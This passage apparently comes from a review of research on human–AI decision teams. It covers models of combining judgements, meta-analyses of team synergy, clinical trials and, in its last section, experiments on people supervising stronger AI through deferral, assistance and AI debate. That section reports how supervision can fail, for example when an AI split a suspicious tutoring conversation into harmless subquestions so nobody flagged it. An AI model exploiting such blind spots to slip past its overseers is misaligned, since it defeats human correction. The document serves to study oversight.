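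She can add so little partly because she sees only the AI's final estimate. The clues they share have a precision of L·tA, or 0.9, so the clues that only she has contribute 0.1. If they pooled the clues themselves and counted each one once, the total precision would be 1 + 1 + 2 − 0.9 = 3.1 and the loss would be 0.323. That gain is larger, but the loss is still only 3 per cent lower than the AI's alone.

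Once tA reaches tH/L, about 2.22 in the example, combining the person's judgement with the AI's adds nothing, even if it is done perfectly. The shared clues then have a precision of L·tA = tH, so the AI already has all the person's information. The picture model has the same kind of limit at h = cm, where the person's judgement contains nothing new.

### Low, middle and high overlap

The example has fairly low overlap. When L is below one half, most of the AI's information is new to the person, so even a weak AI helps her. Synergy lasts from the start until the AI reaches the automation threshold.

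With more overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person perform worse, because most of it repeats what she already knows and she treats all of it as new. If L is 0.67 and t0 and tH are still 1, she does worse with the AI than alone until tA reaches 0.68, and the AI does better without her once tA passes 1.10. There is synergy only between those two values. A hospital that found an early version of such a program made doctors perform worse could be wrong to conclude that a better version would too.

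The period of synergy disappears completely when L exceeds

1/2 + tH / [2(t0 + tH)],

which is 0.75 in the example. Above that level, the person should work alone until the AI is as good as she is, and then the AI should work alone. Showing her the AI's advice is never the best choice. The limit is higher for someone with a lot of evidence of her own, so an expert can benefit from advice at levels of overlap where a novice would do better to ignore it or follow it completely.

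A radiologist and a program that both see only the same scan may well have high overlap. A family doctor who has known a patient for 20 years probably has less overlap with a program that reads the patient's file. These are guesses, because Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to later research.

### Whether automation is inevitable

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves, meaning that the AI alone will eventually do better than a person assisted by it. They state that this assumes people keep using AI as badly as before. A person who learned to combine the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone.

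Learning might not save her job, though. At tA = 2, perfect combination reduces the loss by only about half a per cent, and the model leaves out the cost of her time. She could also match the AI by learning to accept its answer every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* objects that this strategy leaves no reason to involve a person, apart from ethical and legal ones.

The conclusion also depends on overlap staying fixed while the AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that the AI draws its clues at random from everything it can access. If the person knows 45 per cent of that pool, she will know about 45 per cent of the AI's clues whether it has drawn a thousand or a million.

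But if the overlap is constant, a better AI has more of the person's information. At the example's threshold of 1.55, it has 0.45 × 1.55, or about 70 per cent, of her information. Suppose it could never access more than 60 per cent, because the rest came from talking to patients and examining them. Its precision would then stop at 0.6/0.45, or 1.33, which is below the threshold, so the assisted person would remain the better choice.

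A more general condition follows from the same formulas. Let s be the share of the person's information that the AI has, so that s = L·tA/tH. The AI alone does better than the assisted person only if

(2s − 1)(t0 + tA) > tH.

If s is one half or less, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the condition can't hold however capable the AI becomes. For example, an AI with 40 per cent of the person's information and ten times her precision would have a loss of 0.091 alone and 0.089 with her help, even though she double-counts the information they share. This assumes that she knows how much better the AI is and gives its estimate ten times the weight of her own, which many experts would find difficult.

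Automation is inevitable in this model only if the AI acquires more than half of what the person knows. In radiology it probably can, since the scans and most of the patient's history are already digital. It's less likely to learn what a nurse notices while washing a patient. That could change if hospitals recorded consultations or put sensors in wards, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new sources of data would alter the overlap. The limit on automation depends on what people record as well as on how capable AI becomes.

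### Where the person is better

The overlap model treats all cases alike, but a machine that is better on average may be worse at some kinds of case, as KataGo was in the positions that amateurs learned to exploit. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types. Type i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases. On this type, the person alone has loss hᵢ and the algorithm alone has loss aᵢ. The person gives her own judgement a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, so their combined loss on that type is wᵢhᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)aᵢ.

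If the algorithm is better on average, their condition for synergy can be rearranged as

Σ pᵢ·wᵢ·(aᵢ − hᵢ) > 0.

The terms are positive for types of case where the person is better than the algorithm and negative where she is worse. To improve on the algorithm, she therefore has to be better at some types of case and rely on her own judgement mainly in those. If she gives her judgement the same weight in every case, the combined loss is a fixed average of her loss and the algorithm's, which can't be lower than the algorithm's alone.

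Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Half of the patients are of type 1 and half of type 2. The doctor alone is wrong by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50, but the result of combining them varies a great deal:

| | Doctor alone (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm alone (type 1, type 2) | Weight on doctor (type 1, type 2) | Average loss together |
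|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Better-placed trust | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Better-placed trust, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

When the doctor's trust is misplaced, she relies on herself for the patients she is worse at, and the team does worse than either member alone. Better-placed trust lowers the loss to 0.53, almost as good as the algorithm alone. If she had always relied on whichever was better, the loss would have been 0.425, so the team could have outperformed both members. When the doctor's and the algorithm's strengths differ more, the same imperfect reliance is enough for the team to outperform both.

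A doctor can improve on an algorithm's results even when both find the same cases difficult. Both may do worse on blurry images than on clear ones, for example, as long as the doctor is more accurate than the algorithm on one kind and relies on her own judgment there.

A team with synergy can still do worse than the doctor alone for some patients. In the version with larger differences, the average loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team, because she sometimes relies on an algorithm that is worse than she is. Donahue and colleagues prove that a team with synergy cannot improve on the unaided person for every type of case. If the types correspond to groups such as older and younger patients, a hospital could improve its average while one group gained nothing or got worse care.

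One of their results is that synergy is impossible if the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type of case. A person could therefore add nothing to an AI that was better on average and had no remaining weak spots.

However, this result assumes that the team's loss on each type of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's, which the other models don't assume. Suppose the true severity is 3, the doctor estimates 4 and the algorithm estimates 2.5. Their average is 3.25, which is closer to the truth than either estimate. A person who is worse at every type of case could therefore still help if her errors tended to go in a different direction from the algorithm's. The result applies when someone has to choose one of the two answers, and to **deferral**, a rule that sends each case either to the machine or to a person.

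### Why confidence is an unreliable guide

The person has to know in which cases to rely on herself, and confidence seems a natural guide. Suppose that she and the machine are both honest and calibrated, so that when either gives patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, 80 per cent of those patients have it. It then seems reasonably safe to go with whichever is more confident, or to average their probabilities.

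In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by several judges, human or AI, into an answer to a yes-or-no question. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate judge, whatever the cases are like. They prove that the only rules that meet even this very low standard always follow the same judge, except possibly when another judge is completely certain.

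In an invented example of what can go wrong, a doctor and a program each read the same 100 scans. Both are certain and right on 68 of them. The other 32 form two groups of 16, each with 3 healthy patients and 13 sick ones.

In one group, the program can't distinguish the three healthy patients from 12 of the sick ones, so it gives each of those 15 an 80 per cent chance of disease. It is certain that the one remaining patient is sick. The doctor is certain that the 12 are sick, but she can't distinguish the healthy patients from the remaining sick one, so she gives each of those four a 25 per cent chance. In the other group, the doctor and the program swap roles, and both are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

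Working alone, the doctor and the program each misread four scans, three from healthy patients in one group and one from a sick patient in the other. The six healthy patients they misread between them each get 80 per cent from one judge and 25 per cent from the other. The team averages these to 52.5 per cent and calls all six sick, so it reads 94 scans correctly, compared with 96 for the doctor or the program alone. Following the more confident judge instead of averaging gives the same result, because 80 per cent is further from 50 than 25 per cent is.

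Anyone who recorded both judges' ratings and the outcomes would soon notice that patients rated 80 per cent by one judge and 25 per cent by the other are always healthy. With that rule, the team would read all 100 scans correctly. The doctor and the program had enough information between them, but the team could not tell from their separate probabilities how to use it.

Peng and colleagues argue that successful methods for combining judgements rely either on independent errors or on data about how the judges behave together. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor and a program looking at the same scan will make independent errors, so in practice teams need the data. The theorem doesn't conflict with the picture experiment because the formula in that experiment had learned from earlier pictures that both people and machines had labelled. Such data can go out of date when a developer replaces the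 program with a version that makes different mistakes.

The theorem shows that every other rule fails in some possible situation, but not how often such situations occur. It covers only yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. If the aim is instead to give probabilities with a small squared error, averaging the judges' probabilities never does worse than the worse judge.

The exception for certainty suggests that work can be divided safely if one party makes the decisions and the other overrules it only when certain. For example, a program could read scans, and a doctor could overrule it if she saw that a scan belonged to a different patient. Being 95 per cent sure would not be enough for a guarantee, because she might be wrong in exactly those cases where she disagrees with the program. People could keep this role even beside a much stronger machine, but they would have less to do as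 its obvious mistakes became rarer.

### What the models leave out

All these models take the question as given. They assume that it has a correct answer and that everyone agrees how bad each kind of error is. Much professional work consists of deciding these things. A breast-screening programme, for instance, has to decide how many healthy women to call back for each extra cancer it finds. More accurate software improves the available choices, but the programme still has to choose one.

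The models also measure only the result. Donahue and colleagues note that how people reach a decision may sometimes matter more than its accuracy. A defendant may want a judge to hear him even if a program would predict just as well whether he will reoffend.

The mathematics doesn't require that a person choose the goal. An AI could advise a hospital on how many false alarms to accept, and it might predict what patients want better than their doctors do. But a formula for loss can't show whether the AI chose the right goal, because the goal has to be chosen before the loss can be calculated.

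## Experiments with human–AI teams

In theory, a person can improve on a more accurate machine if the two make different mistakes and she knows when to trust it. Researchers have tested this in many experiments. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the team does worse than the better of the two would do alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many experiments tried several set-ups or used several measures, so the total came to 370 results.

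One experiment might score the share of images that people classify correctly and another the error in their predictions of house prices. To put such results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used an effect measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average score − comparison's average score) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between participants, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Synergy compares the team with the person or the AI, whichever did better on average, while augmentation always compares it with the person. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the team scored 2.3 points lower than the person or AI it was compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

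The average for synergy was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so an employer who cared only about the measured result would have done better, on average, to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. The average for augmentation was +0.64.

The results vary widely around the average. In 140 of the 315 results from decision tasks scored on accuracy, the team beat both partners. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because the better partner is chosen after the scores are known, which favours whichever one happened to do well. This matters most when the two partners are about equally good.

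### When the AI was better alone

In the experiments, synergy varied greatly with the kind of task and with whether the person or the AI did better alone.

| Results | Number | Synergy (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |

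When the person alone outperforms the AI alone, synergy and augmentation are the same thing, so the two figures in that row should match. They differ because they come from separate statistical models. A model fitted only to those 121 results gives 0.39 for both.

The last row matters most if AI is going to outperform people at nearly all tasks, because every team would then pair people with a stronger AI. In these experiments, people gained a great deal from a stronger AI but still fell well short of it. Very roughly, they closed a little more than half the gap between their performance alone and the AI's.

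An experiment by Cabrera and co-authors, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, shows the difference clearly because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. People judging the reviews overruled the AI often enough to leave the team four points less accurate than the AI alone.

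Thomas Malone, one of the meta-analysts, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason: the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the set-ups, and people who give their own judgement too much weight do much more damage when the AI is the better judge.

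Synergy was possible even when the AI alone outperformed people alone. The true effects varied so much between experiments that, if they followed a bell curve, about a third of the effects in such cases would be positive. Two experiments that achieved synergy used a fixed division of labour. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent without the feedback and 75 per cent for the therapists. In the other, an AI handled the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and people handled the rest. Together they were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the AI alone and 67 per cent for people alone.

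In both cases the person contributed information or answers, but the AI made the final decision or chose who would answer. In a third experiment, which also used a fixed division of work, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote by themselves. Three experiments are too few to establish a rule, but the first two suggest that the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides, may be a poor one when the AI is stronger.

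The estimated advantage of creative tasks, +0.19, is too uncertain to rule out zero. Teams creating content also beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the AI was usually worse at these tasks than the people. Teams may have done well at creative work because image and text generators were still poor at it, in which case the advantage would shrink as the generators improved.

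### Results with newer AI

The AI systems in the meta-analysis are now old. More than a quarter of the results came from simple statistical models, and 65 came from experiments in which researchers only pretended that an AI was giving the advice. Synergy rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023. But people's gain from using AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, while teams went from slightly worse than the AI alone to much better. Synergy may therefore have risen because the later experiments used AI that was weaker relative to the participants.

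A later meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Removing unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

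There is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, came with a score for the AI alone, so most researchers who study generative AI still don't measure what people add to it. The analysis also relied on AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Their earlier analysis, done by people, reached the same conclusion about different experiments, so the agents' mistakes are less likely to explain the result.

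As before, teams with some division of labour showed more synergy. But researchers did not assign divisions of labour at random across the 420 papers, so the tasks people chose to divide may have suited teams better anyway.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants rarely had the chance to learn this. Participants typically had one session, with 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the papers included feedback on the answers.

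| Condition | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its advice, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its advice, feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation can make bad advice more convincing, but people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. This might be why the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall benefit from explanations.

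The evidence is still weak. The estimate for the most promising combination, explanations with feedback, rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can settle the matter.

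Learning also becomes harder as the AI improves. In 30 cases, an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time makes about three mistakes for the person to learn from. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes in those 30 cases. She would learn from such a session to follow the AI every time, which would remove the loss without producing any synergy. In three experiments with detailed data, Berger and colleagues similarly found that participants moved towards the better-performing AI if they had useful signals about its quality.

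Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A radiologist may not find out for months whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never find out what happened to the patients she sent home.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medical experiments test skilled professionals, often alongside an AI that outperforms them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its predictions as independent of what they had seen, the same double-counting that Amin and colleagues later modelled. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists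 could overcome these errors, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers suspected that the doctors gained so little from the model because they had too little experience in writing prompts.

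Some of the same researchers then tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors the same vignettes and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The AI analysed each case separately, compared its analysis with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and criticised both. Doctors scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw the analysis first. The paper reports the score for the AI alone as 87 per cent in the main comparison and 90 per cent in the summary.

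Since GPT-4 had done about as well alone in the earlier trial, the improvement probably came from the new procedure. The new trial showed clear augmentation but no sign of synergy. The AI alone still scored highest, although its lead over the doctors who used it was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference between the two ways of working, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

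The doctors who answered first could revise their answers afterwards. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Seeing the doctor's answers also changed the AI's. When it had seen the doctor's three initial diagnoses, its own list included all of them in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. The AI's second opinion is less useful if it copies the doctor's, so designers could hide the doctor's answer until the AI has finished.

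A more realistic test used simulated consultations instead of written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65 per cent of consultations without AI and 75 per cent with it. This is another example of augmentation, and it suggests that the benefit does not depend on having the facts of a case already written out.

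Reviews of clinical research have found similar results. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies and found that AI could help clinicians, but that teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

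Doctors may still know things that the AI gets wrong. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that also used written vignettes and combined diagnoses from people and AI systems. The mixed groups were the most accurate because people and AI made systematically different errors. The doctors in the Goh trial may therefore have had useful knowledge but no good way to contribute it.

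None of these comparisons of doctors, AI and the two together involved patients under treatment, and the MASAI trial of breast screening did not test the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients. Vignettes also give the AI an advantage. A large part of a doctor's contribution on a ward is asking the questions, examining the patient and deciding which facts to write down, and in a vignette somebody has already done this.

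### Whether synergy is the right standard

Some researchers think the search for synergy is a mistake. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that a hospital can establish synergy only once it knows the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her. Synergy is also relative, so a bad doctor and a bad program can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. It also doesn't measure the size of the improvement or the resources required to achieve it.

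They propose asking instead whether a patient or regulator has good reason to accept the team's answers. In their view, the answers deserve acceptance if a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability includes past synergy, error rates for different groups of patients, testing under the conditions in which the hospital will use the system, staff training, and checks after each software update. A team can be reliable without synergy. If a program never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a doctor who always accepted its answers would be perfectly reliable.

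That last example shows a weakness in the proposal. The doctor and the program are reliable together, but the doctor doesn't make the answers more accurate. A patient can use a reliability score to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, but a hospital deciding whether to keep a doctor in the process also needs the comparison with the AI alone, to know what would happen without her.

The timing objection is also less serious than it sounds. Doctors learn whether a drug worked in a trial only after the trial, and they use the result to treat later patients. Ferrario and colleagues accept past synergy as evidence in the same way. A more serious problem is that a developer may replace the AI before the results are out, which makes past reliability as doubtful a guide as past synergy.

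Their point about cost is stronger, and they offer a formula for it. Let Δ be the better partner's loss minus the team's loss, and let c be the cost of working together. The net gain is

Δ − λc,

where λ is the smallest improvement that the hospital requires for each unit of cost. Suppose that a program misreads 10 X-rays in 100, that a doctor working with it misreads 6, and that she spends two minutes on each. Her 200 minutes prevent four errors, or one every 50 minutes. If a later program misreads only 1 in 100 and she reduces that to 0.8, she prevents one error every 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Synergy has survived, but each prevented error costs 20 times as much of her time.

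Whether 17 hours is too much depends on the error. It could be worth spending that long to prevent a missed cancer but not a harmless misreading, so a count of errors is not enough to set λ. The formula also applies only when the team is more accurate than both partners, so a team that matched the doctor's accuracy in half her time would get no credit, though many hospitals would welcome it. A full comparison would put a value on the errors and working time of the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together.

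### What these experiments can show about stronger AI

The loss of 0.54 with a stronger AI averages over many different gaps in ability, and people might defer more readily to an AI with a long record of success, so the figure is not a forecast for future systems. But a little misplaced confidence in their own judgment does more damage when the AI is very good. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time and a doctor 80 per cent, and she replaces its answer with her own in five randomly chosen cases per hundred, the error rate nearly doubles, from 1 per cent to 1.95 per cent.

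Small contributions will also be hard to detect. A trial needs about 700 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 90 to 94 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. It needs about 35,000 to detect an improvement from 99 to 99.2 per cent. Having the AI and the team answer the same cases would reduce these numbers, but most of the experiments so far would still be far too small. If an experiment finds no synergy with a very strong AI, people may add nothing, or the researchers may have tested too few cases.

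The experiments are more useful for comparing ways of working. The two trials with the same vignettes suggest that changing the procedure while using much the same model can raise doctors' gains from almost nothing to seven to ten points. Researchers could test deferral rules, feedback and different orders of work in the same way, and repeat the tests with each new model. They would learn less about tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. The 2024 meta-analysis excluded these tasks because they have no solo scores to compare with the team's.

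All of these designs depend on somebody knowing the right answer. In the vignette trials, doctors graded the responses against a scoring guide that experts had written. If an AI became better than those experts, graders would sometimes mark its correct answers wrong, and a doctor who overruled it would get credit for agreeing with the experts' mistake. The trials would then make people look more useful than they were. In diagnosis, researchers can often wait for a biopsy or see how the patient fares, but a legal strategy or a company's reorganisation may never produce such a clear result.

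## Experiments in supervising a stronger AI

Supervision is a common answer to the question of what people will do once AI outperforms them at nearly everything. Licklider already wanted people to judge the computer's results, and experienced programmers now spend more of their time reviewing code. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) makes supervision a principle for software teams, with AI agents proposing changes and accountable people approving or rejecting any that alter an earlier decision. Such changes are rare, so people could keep up even if agents changed the code all day.

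A supervisor who is worse at the task than the AI still has to recognise bad work. A radiologist who would have missed a tumour herself may well approve a report that misses it too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, adds that people struggle when an agent works faster than they can check. More reviewers could solve the speed problem, but they wouldn't help if none of them understood the work.

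### When checking is easier than doing the work

A weaker supervisor may be able to supervise a stronger AI because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a 300-page lease lets the tenant leave early. If an AI points to a clause that allows it, she can check the answer in a minute. If the AI replies that there is no such clause, she can check only by reading the whole lease, which is as much work as finding the answer herself. Supervisors often face this harder kind of check, because approving work usually means accepting that it contains no serious mistake.

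*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) gives some evidence that people can check answers more accurately than they can produce them. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, people answered less accurately than a small language model, which got 46 per cent right. Their accuracy rose to 53 per cent when they critiqued the model's answers, and to 56 per cent when they judged the model's own critiques of answers. However, the model got more than half the questions wrong, so the people supervising it had many mistakes to find.

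### Sending doubtful cases to people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources, including expert science questions, factual searches, long stories, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They recruited more than 420 people online, and at least three answered each question. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

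The researchers dropped one source of questions because the AI got 98 per cent of them right, and used some of the other questions to tune their methods. On the remaining 952, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The researchers tried several deferral rules, which sent questions to people when the AI was unsure. The best rules reached 69.3 per cent, only four more correct answers than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to show that the difference wasn't due to chance.

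People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78 per cent. The actual rules found very few of these questions, because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The same idea had worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that had both people and an AI fact-check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the people's majority verdict was right 80.6 per cent of the time. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the other 280, the combined verdicts were right 89.3 per cent of the time.

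A short formula shows why the two results differ. If people take over a share q of the cases, and on those cases they are right with frequency h and the AI with frequency a, accuracy rises by

q × (h − a).

In the fact-checking experiment, people took over 14.6 per cent of the sentences. They were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent, a gain of 1.6 percentage points across all sentences. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people were no better than the AI even on a group of questions chosen because the AI was least confident about them. The majority answer among people was right 35.2 per cent of the time, and the AI's answer 37.7 per cent.

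The kind of task probably explains much of this. Three of Xu and colleagues' four extra correct answers came from factual searches, the category closest to fact-checking. Jain and colleagues also slightly inflated their result by choosing the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to report it, whereas Xu and colleagues set theirs on separate questions.

### Helping people catch the AI's mistakes

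AI assistance might help people outperform the AI on its low-confidence questions, even if they can't do so unaided. Xu and colleagues tried two forms of assistance on these questions. In "top-2 assistance", people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. In "subtask delegation", the AI split each question into parts, about nine on average, and answered those where its confidence was high. People answered the rest, and the AI combined everything into a final answer.

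The table gives the share of correct answers from individuals, not majorities, on the 122 low-confidence test questions.

| | All 122 questions | AI alone right (46) | AI alone wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without assistance | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top-2 assistance | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

Top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy by ten points, to about the AI's own level. Two thirds of that gain came from people accepting the AI's correct suggestions on the 46 questions it got right on its own. A supervisor can improve on the AI only on the 76 questions it got wrong, and there the gain was only 5.3 points, which could easily be chance.

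People adopted a suggestion 61 per cent of the time even when the AI's own answer was wrong, which Xu and colleagues describe as overreliance. Jain and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which people rely too much on an AI if its help makes them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. By that standard there was no overreliance here, since people did slightly better on those questions with help, though the suggestions did little to help them find the AI's mistakes.

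The assistance worked best when it made answers easier to check, such as by pointing people to the relevant part of a long story. It worked badly on tedious questions such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, where checking the answer means working it out again. Some people who would have worked carefully on their own seem to have relied on the AI's answer instead.

Subtask delegation did slightly worse than no assistance, although according to the paper's introduction both methods improved people's accuracy. Results varied widely by type of question. On factual searches that required several look-ups, the majority's accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but on the 17 deception questions the majority's accuracy fell to zero. The AI had split one suspicious conversation with a tutor into ten questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.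 These groups of questions are very small, but the gardening example shows how a supervisor can check every part of a task correctly and still miss the main problem.

The participants were crowd workers, and experts might have caught many more errors on the science questions. But GPT-5-mini was well below the best models even when the researchers collected their data, and a stronger model would leave fewer errors to catch. These limitations bias the result in opposite directions, so it is not obviously too pessimistic about people.

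Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers different parts of the AI's output for sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Showing its reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3 per cent.

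In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. The practised raters reached a combined 90.3 per cent without assistance, so practice may also explain part of the earlier rise to 91.3 per cent.

### Debate between AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. Each debater would have a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge would not have to find them. This should make the answers easier to check if false claims are harder to defend than true ones.

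Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

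The improvement is encouraging, but the judges ended up only somewhat better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent. The two groups also started from different levels, and each had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Combining several judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help.

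The paper's title is a little misleading about AI judges, because debate helped some of them and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be chance. Both were far more accurate than the human judges before and after the debate, probably because they already knew many of the facts. An employer would therefore have picked either model over a person to supervise work on these questions.

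Carro and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but often did no better than asking the judge directly when everyone had the same information. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stronger AI would meet that condition. But another experiment they cite found that debate can reduce accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, so debate may work only while the gap in ability is moderate.

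A single persuasive adviser is riskier. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with a stronger AI adviser, whether or not it was right, and so became less accurate as the adviser improved.

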